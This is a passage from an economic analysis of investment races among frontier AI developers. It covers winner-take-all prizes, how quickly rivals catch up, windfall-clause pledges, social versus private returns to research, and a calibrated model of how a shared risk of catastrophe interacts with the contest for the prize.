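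| 100 / 0 | 10.1 | 1.6 | 7.9 | 35.8 |
| 90 / 10 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 36.8 |
| 75 / 25 | 6.25 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 37.5 |
| 60 / 40 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 12.2 | 36.7 |
| 50 / 50 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 14.4 | 35.0 |

In the top row, the loser also forfeits some profit it was already making, so the firms spend even more than in a winner-take-all race. In the bottom row, each firm is indifferent to which one wins, and they spend half the cooperative amount. They lose more profit this way than by racing for the whole prize. They still spend something because neither is paid until one of them succeeds. Reinganum found the same when imitators earn as much as the innovator.

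With a 75/25 split, a place in the race is worth $25 billion, exactly what the loser receives, so Doraszelski's dividing line for firms that pay as they go applies here too. Stewart had earlier considered varying the loser's share in *Noncooperative Oligopoly and Preemptive Innovation without Winner-Take-All* (1983), which studied rivals searching for a valuable resource. Only one way of dividing the profits led them to search at the rate a cartel would choose, and it always gave the losers something.

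Wu (2023), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, derives a similar rule for researchers who do not know whether a breakthrough is possible. Each divides their effort between the research and a safe activity with a steady income. They behave like a cooperating group only if losing leaves them exactly as well off as the safe activity. If losers get more than that, everyone leaves the work to others and the group gives up too early. If losers get less, researchers persist with failing projects because they fear that somebody else will succeed. The right payment to losers does not depend on what the winner receives, so the researchers could agree on it without estimating the prize. They also would not need to observe each other's effort.

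In the up-front race, the critical share depends heavily on how patient the firms are. At a discount rate of 1 percent, two firms overinvest unless the loser gets at least 77 percent as much as the winner. At a discount rate of 50 percent, they underinvest once the loser gets more than 6 percent as much. Adding firms lowers the critical share, to 26 percent with four firms and 19 percent with eight, because cooperating firms would spend less on each laboratory. But with eight firms, the seven losers would together collect 57 percent of the prize at that share, so overinvestment disappears only if the winner takes no more than about 43 percent.

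### How long leads last now

The speed at which AI's losers catch up is one indication of how much they might keep. Open-weight models are a useful test because any competitor can download and run them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of capabilities; its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, since developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen.

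Imitation was already this fast in 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 a composite score of 95.5 on a set of benchmarks. DeepSeek's open-weight V3 scored 94.1 that December.

Much of a leading model's revenue also moves to rivals, although matching its capability doesn't guarantee this. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Once a leading model is established there, its share of revenue halves within 12 weeks and falls by 96 percent in a year. Newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of what it loses. Adjusted for quality, prices fall by about 70 percent a year, so a capability that sells for $100 today would sell for about $9 in two years.

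These figures describe individual models, and companies hold their positions for much longer. Zhang and colleagues find that after a release puts a developer ahead of its main rivals, about half of its lead in capability disappears within 12 to 17 months. The revenue it gained shows no measurable decline within a year, because customers move to its later models. In the first half of 2026, three developers each had more than 5 percent of the marketplace's paid revenue. Together they had about 81 percent, an average of 27 percent each, though the average does not show how far the largest developer was ahead.

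OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so they probably leave faster than most, but how fast depends on the task. A leading model loses half its share of programming in nine weeks and half its share of role-play in seven months, while its share of translation does not decline. The data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly.

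So the current market is not winner-take-all. But no developer has yet crossed the threshold they are racing toward. Their current revenue is good evidence of how fast rivals catch up, but weaker evidence of what those rivals would earn after a much larger advance.

### A jump in capability and a jump in profit

Suppose a new capability would earn a sole seller $120 billion a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that income is worth $1.2 trillion. One firm develops the capability first, and its rival matches it four months later at no extra cost. Each then earns 44 percent of what a sole seller would, the figure for two firms in one of Reinganum's examples. The winner receives about $555 billion in total and the loser $516 billion. The jump in capability is enormous, but coming first is worth only $39 billion more than coming second, which is the profit from four months as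 the only seller. The loser receives 93 percent as much as the winner, and at that share two firms with the arrival rates of the $100 billion race would underinvest.

Fast imitation does not always have this effect, because it may leave the loser with little to earn. The next table shows the loser's share for different lags and degrees of competition after the loser catches up.

| Each firm's profit once both have the capability, relative to a sole seller's | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 10 years |
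|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 93% | 67% | 21% |
| 10% | 75% | 31% | 5% |
| 1% | 23% | 4% | 1% |

If the total prize is again $100 billion, firms overinvest whenever the loser's share is below one third. They overinvest even with a four-month lag if competition then cuts each firm's profit to 1 percent of what a sole seller would earn. Both payoffs are then small, but the firm that was first gets nearly all the money. A short lag therefore shrinks the prize but doesn't necessarily divide it more equally.

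Current profits suggest that AI is not in the bottom row of the table. Zhang and colleagues report a median gross margin of 73 percent, and quality-adjusted prices are falling because companies release new models, while they rarely cut the prices of existing ones. However, gross margins exclude the cost of developing the models. If the loser has to pay for most of the development again to catch up, its payoff is smaller than the table suggests.

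How a follower catches up also affects spending before anyone wins. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) notes that a leader's extra research can help a trailing firm or hinder it. The follower's next dollar of research becomes more productive if knowledge leaks through imitation and people changing jobs, and less productive if patents are strong and leaks are few. A leader whose discoveries leak quickly has less reason to spend on extending its lead.

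### Reasons a lead might last

The case for a winner-take-all prize is that crossing the threshold would make catching up harder than it is now. One reason is that a training run costs the same however many customers use the model, so a developer with more customers spends less on training per customer. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a leading model that cost $100 million to $1 billion to train must reach annualized sales of roughly $300 million to $3 billion within a month of launch to repay its training. Such costs limit how many developers can survive at the frontier, but they do not reduce the number to one. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counted four substantial providers of closed models in a review of 2025.

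Customers might also help a leader improve. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which a company that only publishes its weights would find harder to collect. More revenue would then pay for more investment.

Whether such a lead is worth money depends on what customers want. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares leading models, whose computing budgets grow exponentially, with models trained on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap between them eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On measures without a limit, the gap usually lasts, unless performance grows extremely slowly with computing power.

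For example, suppose that both kinds of model start with an error rate of 10 percent, and that halving it takes 90 times as much effective computing power, roughly the figure Fogelson and colleagues give. Suppose also that effective computing power grows tenfold a year for the leader and threefold for the follower. Their error rates are about 0.3 and 1.8 percent after 10 years, and about 0.01 and 0.3 percent after 20. Over the second decade, the difference in accuracy shrinks from 1.6 to 0.3 percentage points, but the follower goes from making about six times as many errors as the leader to about 40 times as many. A customer who checks every answer would hardly notice the difference, while one who wants an AI to work unsupervised for months might pay a great deal for the better model.

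The most detailed argument for a lasting lead comes from Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report. It models two competing economies, with gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. Normally these gaps fade as knowledge spreads and the follower invests. Sytsma finds three ways a lead can grow instead:

- AI speeds up AI research, so that a bigger lead in quality grows faster.
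- Using AI more widely makes it better, and better AI leads to wider use.
- The leader spends its extra income on hardware that the follower cannot afford.

A lead can grow when better quality attracts more use and more use improves quality, even if the gap in each would fade by itself. If both gaps fade at 20 percent a year, the lead grows when the product of the two feedback rates, from quality to use and from use to quality, exceeds 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

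In about half of Sytsma's 4,000 simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Only about a fifth converged. These shares depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the inputs, so they should not be read as probabilities. The strength of AI's effect on its own progress was drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means that leads in quality reinforce themselves in more than 60 percent of the draws. Those draws account for 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The result therefore mostly shows what happens if AI research speeds itself up in a way that rivals cannot copy.

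It also concerns whole economies. Rival companies in one country hire from the same pool of researchers and buy from the same suppliers, so knowledge and hardware probably spread between them faster than between hostile blocs. A country could keep its lead while several of its companies shared the profits.

Still, a lag of a few months today does not rule out a lasting lead. Sytsma uses an earlier estimate, by Eth and Davidson, that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. If a leader automated its research and its rivals did so four months later, they would trail by the equivalent of 12 to 24 months of progress at today's pace. How close the prize came to winner-take-all would depend on whether the leader could turn that gap into profit or a longer lag. Present market shares cannot settle this, but given those shares, anyone who expects one company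 to keep nearly everything needs to explain why automating AI research would slow imitation.

### Agreements to share the prize

Developers could also agree in advance to divide the prize more evenly. The best-known proposal is the *windfall clause*, which O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020. Each developer would promise to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to an earlier model in which firms gain speed by cutting corners on safety. The donation narrows the gap between winning and losing, so firms take more care.

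The effect of a pledge to share the prize depends on who gets the money. Suppose the two firms in the $100 billion race each pledge to give away a quarter of the prize if they win. If the winner pays this $25 billion to the loser, each firm cuts its spending from $10.1 billion to the cooperative $6.25 billion. If the money goes to causes that neither firm cares about, each still spends $7.2 billion, because the pledge works like a tax that reduces W to $75 billion and leaves L at zero. Two cooperating firms that expected to keep only $75 billion would spend $4.7 billion each, so the overinvestment ratio is still about 1.5.

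A donation raises the loser's payoff only if the loser values what the donation achieves. Suppose each firm values a donated dollar at 50 cents, whoever gives it. If the winner donates half the prize, it keeps $50 billion, and each firm values the donation at $25 billion. This has the same effect as a 75/25 split, so the firms spend the cooperative amount. With a larger pledge, they spend too little. If the winner donates everything, W and L are both $50 billion and each firm spends only $3 billion.

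In the model Bova and colleagues use, a complete pledge can be best because it removes any reason to cut corners and the firms do not choose how much to spend. In the $100 billion race, the same pledge would cut spending to half the cooperative level. A pledge strong enough to make developers careful may therefore lead each to wait for the others to fund the research. Underinvestment by this standard would be bad for the firms, though not necessarily for customers and bystanders.

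Letting later inventors sell the same product carries a similar risk. Denicolo' and Franzoni (2010) argue in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races* that it may turn a race into a waiting game. Unlike a payment from the winner, it may also encourage firms to spend money reinventing what already exists. They conclude that winner-take-all is better for society in many cases, especially in highly innovative industries.

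Developers would also have to agree to share the prize. Two equal firms that agree on the 75/25 split each gain about $0.9 billion in expected profit, but a firm that knows it is ahead may refuse. If the leader's arrival rate is 8 percent, its rival's is 2 percent, and neither changes its spending, promising the loser $25 billion costs the leader $7.5 billion on average. That is more than four times what two equal firms together lose by racing. A spending-only agreement is therefore easiest to reach before anyone knows who is ahead. Wu similarly finds that when some researchers are more productive than others, no single payment to losers can give every researcher the right incentive.

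The risk of disaster makes agreement easier. In Bova and colleagues' model, a disaster destroys the whole prize, so even a known leader may gain more from a safer race than it gives up in donations. If its system would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the leader can gain from a suitable clause as long as it values a donated dollar at 33 cents or more. The clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so no firm risks being the only one bound by it. Enforcement is harder because, as O'Keefe and colleagues recognized, a company that had just won such a prize might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

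## Whether society would also want less spending

If the two firms in the $100 billion race cut their spending to the cooperative level, both would gain, but the new capability would arrive about two years later on average. Future users would bear that delay without sharing the firms' gain. The cooperative level does not account for them because it maximizes only the firms' joint profit, as a cartel would. That profit excludes what customers gain beyond the price they pay, what firms outside the race learn from the research, and what later inventors build on it.

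### When business stealing outweighs the benefit to others

Suppose that success brings everyone else a benefit E, on top of the winner's prize V. Bringing success forward is then worth more to society than to the firms together, and the condition for the socially efficient level is

h′ r(V + E) / (r + Nh)² = 1.

The Nash condition has V(r + (N − 1)h) in place of r(V + E). Firms therefore spend more than is socially efficient only if

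(N − 1)hV > rE,

where h is each firm's arrival rate at the Nash level. The left side is business stealing, and the right side is the benefit of speed that the firms fail to capture. Overinvestment by society's standard requires business stealing to be the larger of the two.

In the $100 billion race, h is about 6.3 percent at the Nash level and the discount rate is 10 percent, so the two sides are equal when E is about $63 billion. The cooperative level is $6.25 billion per firm and the Nash level is $10.1 billion. Neither depends on E, so both are the same in every row of the table. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

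| Benefit to others | Efficient spending per firm | Nash spending relative to efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| 63 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 17.6 | 0.6 |

When others gain $100 billion from the capability, the firms spend 60 percent more than a cartel would and 17 percent less than society would want. Racing reduces the firms' combined profit by $1.7 billion, but getting the capability sooner is worth $5.9 billion to everyone else.

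The size of E depends partly on how much of its product's value the winner can capture through its prices. A sole seller that charges everyone the same price and faces a straight-line demand curve leaves its customers a gain equal to half its profit. In this race that gain would be $50 billion, so the firms would overspend slightly even by society's standard, unless outside firms and later inventors gained another $13 billion. With four firms, business stealing is stronger, and others would have to gain about $160 billion before the spending stopped being excessive.

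### What customers gain from better models

Zhang and colleagues make this comparison for AI models, using their data from the OpenRouter marketplace. They assume *logit demand*, in which each buyer weighs capability against price, with a random element for how well a model suits the buyer's task. A developer that improves its model attracts customers from every alternative in proportion to that alternative's market share. Some of these customers leave rival developers, which lose profit. Others leave the "outside option", made up of free services and many small models, which is assumed to earn nothing.

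Dividing the profit that rivals lose by the uncaptured benefit, which is what buyers gain from the better model without paying for it, gives

price sensitivity × gross margin × rivals' combined market share.

Price sensitivity is roughly the percentage of sales that a small seller loses when it raises its price by 1 percent. How much buyers care about capability does not affect the comparison, because caring more raises both amounts equally.

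The three largest developers have an average share of 27 percent, which leaves 19 percent for the outside option. If the developers are equal and each sets its most profitable price given its rivals' prices, business stealing is 0.54/0.73, or about 74 percent, of the uncaptured benefit. Society would then value a small improvement in capability 17 percent more than the developer does, so developers invest too little.

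The 0.74 is also the fraction of a better model's new customers who come from rivals. Under this pricing rule, buyers' gain from a small improvement equals the developer's margin on all the new customers it attracts. Rivals lose the same margin, but only on the customers who leave them. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1, and is below 1 whenever some new customers come from the outside option. The assumptions about demand and pricing guarantee underinvestment, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and the data determine only its size.

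They therefore repeat the calculation without the pricing rule. Their estimates of price sensitivity run from 0.69 to 2.05, and with margins of 40 to 80 percent the ratio lies between 0.15 and 0.89. This evidence is better but still has weaknesses. At a price sensitivity of 0.69, a developer could increase its revenue by raising its price, so it is hard to see why it would not do so. Nobody outside the companies knows the margins on closed models. Zhang and colleagues infer margins from open-weight models by comparing the developer's price with the lowest price another company charges to run the same model. At the highest price sensitivity, a margin above 90 percent would reverse the conclusion.

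The ratio also depends on the assumption that developers are equal. Anthropic led the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks, with between a third and two thirds of paid revenue. If price sensitivity were 1.87 and the margin 73 percent, the ratio would again be 0.74 for three equal developers, but it would be 0.49 for a leader with 45 percent of the market and 1.04 for a developer with 5 percent. As in Loury's race, business stealing makes up more of a small firm's gain, so society might want more investment from the leader and less from its smallest rivals.

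Better open-weight models lower the ratio. During the period studied, these models closed about half of their capability gap with the frontier. Zhang and colleagues calculate that narrowing the gap by the same amount again would lower the ratio from 0.74 to 0.51, because a developer with a better model would draw a larger share of its customers from alternatives that earn no developer a profit.

### How often developers should release models

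These ratios assume that rivals don't respond. To let them respond, Zhang and colleagues simulate a race between two developers. The research frontier advances steadily, and each month each developer either pays to release a model at the frontier or keeps its current one. A cartel chooses releases to maximize the developers' joint profit, while a planner also counts buyers' gains. The planner's choice depends on how sensitive buyers are to price, because an improvement is worth more in dollars to less sensitive buyers. The table gives releases per developer per year.

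| Cost of a release (% of annual market revenue) | Cartel | Competing developers | Planner, price sensitivity 1.87 | Planner, price sensitivity 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4 |

For costs between 1 and 3 percent, the simulation finds no equilibrium without random choices. At all other costs, competing developers release more often than a cartel would and less often than the planner would. At a cost of 4 percent, they spend about 15 percent more on releases than a cartel would, but the planner would have them release at least twice as often as they do.

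The simulation's demand estimates come from 11,004 weekly observations of 261 model versions sold between February 2024 and May 2026. Zhang and colleagues estimate the cost of a release by comparing the cost of training a frontier model with the leading developers' revenue, which gives a range from a few tenths of a percent to a few percent of revenue. The leading developers release models four to six times a year, and the simulated developers do the same when a release costs 0.4 to 0.8 percent.

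The planner's release frequencies are probably too high, because buyers in the simulation switch to a better model immediately and for free. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment takes five and a half weeks, partly because buyers have to test a new model on their own work. Twelve releases a year is also the most that a monthly simulation allows. A more serious limit for judging AI spending is that the simulated frontier advances at the same speed whatever the developers do, so the simulation can address how often to sell improvements but not how much to spend on making them.

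### What other firms learn

Besides buyers' gains, E includes what firms learn from research they did not pay for, which economists call a *technology spillover*. Spillovers are hard to measure because other companies can learn from a firm's research while also losing sales to the products that come out of it.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close American firms were in technology, using their patents, and in products, using their sales by industry. Research by firms with similar technology raised a company's value, while research by firms with similar products lowered it. The spillover effect was much larger, and the social return to research was at least twice the private return.

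*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) updated the original study, covering 1,985 firms instead of 705 and extending the data to 2015. It estimated a private return of 13.6 percent and a social return of 57.7 percent, compared with 20.7 and 55.0 percent in the original. An extra dollar of accumulated research thus raises the output of the firm that pays for it by 13.6 cents. The formulas divide this into about 3.5 cents from the firm's own higher productivity and 10.1 cents taken from competitors. The social return excludes the 10.1 cents, which is only a transfer, and adds 54.2 cents of extra output at firms that use similar technology.

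Most of the private return is therefore business stealing, and without spillovers these firms would be doing far too much research. Once spillovers are included, they do too little. The private return would exceed the social return only if the spillover estimate were more than five times too high. But the calculation assumes that all firms are the same size and equally linked to one another, and that half of the market value a firm loses to its competitors' research reflects lost output.

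*Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1998) uses estimated returns to calculate the best level of research spending and, on conservative assumptions, puts it at least two to four times the actual level. For AI developers, by contrast, the BIS paper estimates spending at 1.5 times the efficient level.

Averages across American industry may not carry over to AI, because much of what AI companies spend goes to data centers and chips, and others learn less from that spending than from research. A cartel of AI developers would count anything its members learned from each other, so spillovers between them also lower the overinvestment ratio. Only what people outside the cartel learn makes society's preferred level of spending differ from the cartel's.

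### What later inventors need

A prize that one firm keeps can also affect later inventions. *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) starts with a single invention and a patent that gives the winner the invention's full social value. Suppose one firm alone would succeed with probability 50 percent, two firms would raise the chance that at least one succeeds to 70 percent, and each firm's research costs $10 billion. The second firm adds 20 percentage points, so society wants it to take part only if the invention is worth more than $50 billion. But each firm has a 35 percent chance of getting the patent, so the second firm joins once the invention is worth about $29 billion, which is the familiar excess with E equal to zero.

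Their conclusion changes when each invention builds on the one before and different firms have different ideas. An imitator may find an improvement the original inventor would have missed. Without patents, firms generally still do less research than is best for society, but the shortfall is smaller than for a single invention. Patents reduce innovation on average, because a patent's owner can block the next step and may not know enough about a rival's prospects to set a license fee that suits both. The result holds only if imitation takes some investment, so that the original inventor still earns something.

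Bessen and Maskin point to American software, where courts strengthened patent protection in the 1980s and 1990s. The firms that acquired most of the new patents reduced their research spending relative to sales. If the winner of an AI race could stop others from building on its work, the loss of later inventions might matter more to society than any money wasted during the race.

Racing can also end research too soon. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) models an invention that keeps improving for as long as its inventor works on it. A firm that delays its patent may lose everything to a rival, and this fear of pre-emption pushes firms to patent early. Other forces push toward delay. For example, each firm ignores the research costs its rivals would save if it ended the race. When Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted the model to the American seed industry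 of the late 1980s, fear of pre-emption outweighed the forces toward delay. The best research time was 43 percent longer than the actual time, and the patented seeds had 62 percent of the value they could have had. In such an industry, society would want fewer competitors but more work on each product.

### Too many laboratories

The strongest reasons to think that society would want less spending are duplicated research and private gains that create nothing of value. Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1971 that an inventor can profit simply from knowing about a discovery before anyone else. Eli Whitney had trouble collecting royalties on his cotton gin, but he could have bought land suitable for cotton before its price rose. His profit would have come at the expense of whoever sold him the land, so gains of this kind can reward research far beyond its value to society.

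Tandon (1983), in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, found that an industry can do too much research even when each firm does too little, because too many firms enter. In the $100 billion race, suppose again that others gain $100 billion from success and that each laboratory costs $5 billion to open. Eight firms enter, as before, and each spends another $4.3 billion on research. A planner would open four laboratories and spend $5.6 billion on research at each. Including opening costs, the competing firms spend $75 billion in total, compared with $43 billion under the planner.

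With only two firms, the same benefit to others meant that the firms spent too little. Whether society would want more or less spending therefore depends on the number of firms as well as the size of E. It may want more if only three or four developers can enter the race, and less if the race attracts many similar laboratories.

*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 2000) combines the opposing forces in one model of economic growth. Duplicated research and profits taken from earlier inventors push firms toward too much research, while knowledge spillovers and gains that firms can't capture push them toward too little. With realistic parameter values, the model economy typically did too little research. The only exceptions involved duplication, so the case for less AI spending is stronger if developers mostly repeat one another's work.

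## How a shared risk of catastrophe changes the comparison

The races compared so far can waste money but endanger nobody. If hurrying can also cause a catastrophe that destroys every firm's business, the firms share a reason to go slowly, and cooperative spending falls. Nash spending falls by less, because each firm counts only the damage to itself.

Suppose three labs are each worth $1 trillion unless a catastrophe makes them all worthless. One lab can take a shortcut that lets it finish a month sooner, which is worth $2.5 billion to it, but adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The added danger costs that lab $2 billion on average, so it takes the shortcut. But the danger also costs each of the other two labs $2 billion, so the three together are $3.5 billion worse off. If all three take the shortcut, each gains $2.5 billion and loses $6 billion on average. The labs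 go too fast even without a prize to compete for, and a prize would make them go faster still.

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

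### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, quantifies both the shared risk of catastrophe and the contest for the prize. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout the period. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab ends every lab's business.

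The *hazard* is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. Slowing down raises the total hazard because the lab spends more months running dangerous systems, but it also lowers the total because the lab knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by nearly two thirds. Let V be the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay.

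A month's delay costs the labs together a fraction r of what they stand to earn, where r is the monthly discount rate, and saves them a fraction V. They should accept the delay if V is at least r. One of them will win the prize in any case, so it doesn't affect their decision.

A lab deciding alone produces only 1/N of the danger, so its own delay saves it only V/N. The delay costs it r and also lowers its chance of winning. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how sensitive the contest is to speed. If π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn, the lower chance of winning costs the lab κπ(N − 1)/N. It accepts the delay if V/N covers both costs, which means that

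V ≥ Nr + κπ(N − 1).

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. With these values, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if V is at least 8.3 percent, while cooperating labs accept it when V is at least 0.25 percent. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and the cooperating labs take 69 months with a 6 percent chance.

Dividing the racing lab's requirement by r gives N + κπ(N − 1)/r, which is 33 here. Like the marginal-return ratio in a race without catastrophe, this ratio rises with the number of rivals and falls with the discount rate. It would be 9 at a discount rate of 1.25 percent a month, or about 15 percent a year. For very impatient firms it approaches N, rather than 1 as in the race without catastrophe, because each lab still ignores the losses it might cause the others.

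The next table separates the two forces.

| What each lab takes into account | V needed to accept a month's delay | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative level | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Own part of the hazard, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| All the hazard its research adds, with the contest | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
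| Nash level | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |

If we remove the contest from the race first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and cooperation. If we first make each lab count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap. The order matters because the effects of the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard it adds behaves as if every benefit of speed, including its better odds of winning, were three times as large.

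The contest also explains less of the gap when catastrophe is less likely. If the chance of catastrophe at racing speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second, an average of 44 percent.

Racing labs devote about 800 times as large a share of their computing power to capability research as cooperating labs do. This ratio does not measure overinvestment, because computing power doubles every six months in both cases. Cooperating labs use nearly all of theirs to serve customers, and they can still finish in 69 months because by then they have almost 3,000 times as much computing power as they started with. The model therefore suggests that labs advance too fast with the computers they own, but it does not show that they buy too many.

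The 6 percent is also only the risk the labs would choose for themselves. Gan leaves out the harm to everyone else and the benefit to customers from earlier AI. If the harm outweighs the benefit, the best pace for society would be even slower.

### What Gan assumes

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, and picks the value of κ that produces this share. Discounting and the shared danger explain 0.75 of the 8.3 percent, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. We therefore cannot learn from the model whether real labs would race this fast.

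Nobody has measured κ, and the results depend heavily on it. When κ is 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds by 2.5. If κ were half as large, the labs would use 8 percent of their computing power for capability research and take 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If κ were twice as large, they would use all their computing power not needed for safety research on capability research.

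The model calculates how cooperating labs would behave given the assumed dangers. The result depends on the assumption that waiting makes AI safer. Gan sets the pace of safety learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project gave the 40 percent figure for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes that the pause would lower the risk to the same level. If safety knowledge didn't grow with time, delay would only prolong the danger, and even cooperating labs would not slow down.

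For some inputs, such as a takeoff that lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes 50 percent an equilibrium. Each month is then so dangerous that hurrying greatly reduces exposure to the risk, and a lab whose rivals use 50 percent does better by either almost stopping or going as fast as it can. If κ stays at 0.075, labs race at the maximum in a 9-month takeoff.

The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the shared danger alone would then push labs past 50 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, but argues that a full-speed takeoff should be riskier than these general estimates suggest. That seems reasonable, but anyone who thinks the survey figures apply to a full-speed takeoff would have to reject this calibration's account of the contest.

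Some policy comparisons depend less on the exact numbers. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. In the model, racing labs speed up when they do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, capability research would rise from 50 to 75 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. Cooperating labs with the same safety share would reduce it to 4 percent.

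Publishing every capability finding immediately would do more. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up and endanger all of them equally, so each would accept a delay whenever V was at least r. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also use what they publish.

### More firms and more resources

Adding labs makes each one race harder in Gan's model. The table keeps the size of the prize and κ fixed.

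| Labs | V needed to accept a month's delay | Relative to the cooperative level | Share for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 20 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 33 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 43 | 95% | 81% |

These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

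The opposite can happen if the risks from each player don't add together. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that the overall risk depends only on the most reckless player's choice. A player that is more careful than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all players end up equally reckless. How much restraint they can sustain depends on the player that most wants to win.

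In that model, the danger is greatest with two competitors, as long as winning is worth less to them than avoiding catastrophe. With more players, a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, but it still endangers the reckless player's own survival. If winning is worth twice as much as avoiding catastrophe, the pressure to be reckless is strongest with three players, according to Polborn's formula. Whether a merger of AI labs would reduce the danger therefore depends partly on whether each lab adds its own risk or the least careful lab sets the risk for all.

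Limited resources may also force firms to choose between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

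With enough competitors, a catastrophe becomes so likely that even the winner can expect a loss. But as in Tan's pre-emption model, a firm that stays out still suffers the catastrophe. Dziuda explains in an article by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, more resources can make AGI safer because firms can spend more on both speed and safety, while above it, more resources raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms, and higher spending per firm does not by itself indicate greater danger.

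Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that if one company can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's calibration this effect is modest. When one of the three labs adopts the cooperative research share, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, an improvement about a quarter as large as a rule for all three would bring.

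### When firms slow down unaided

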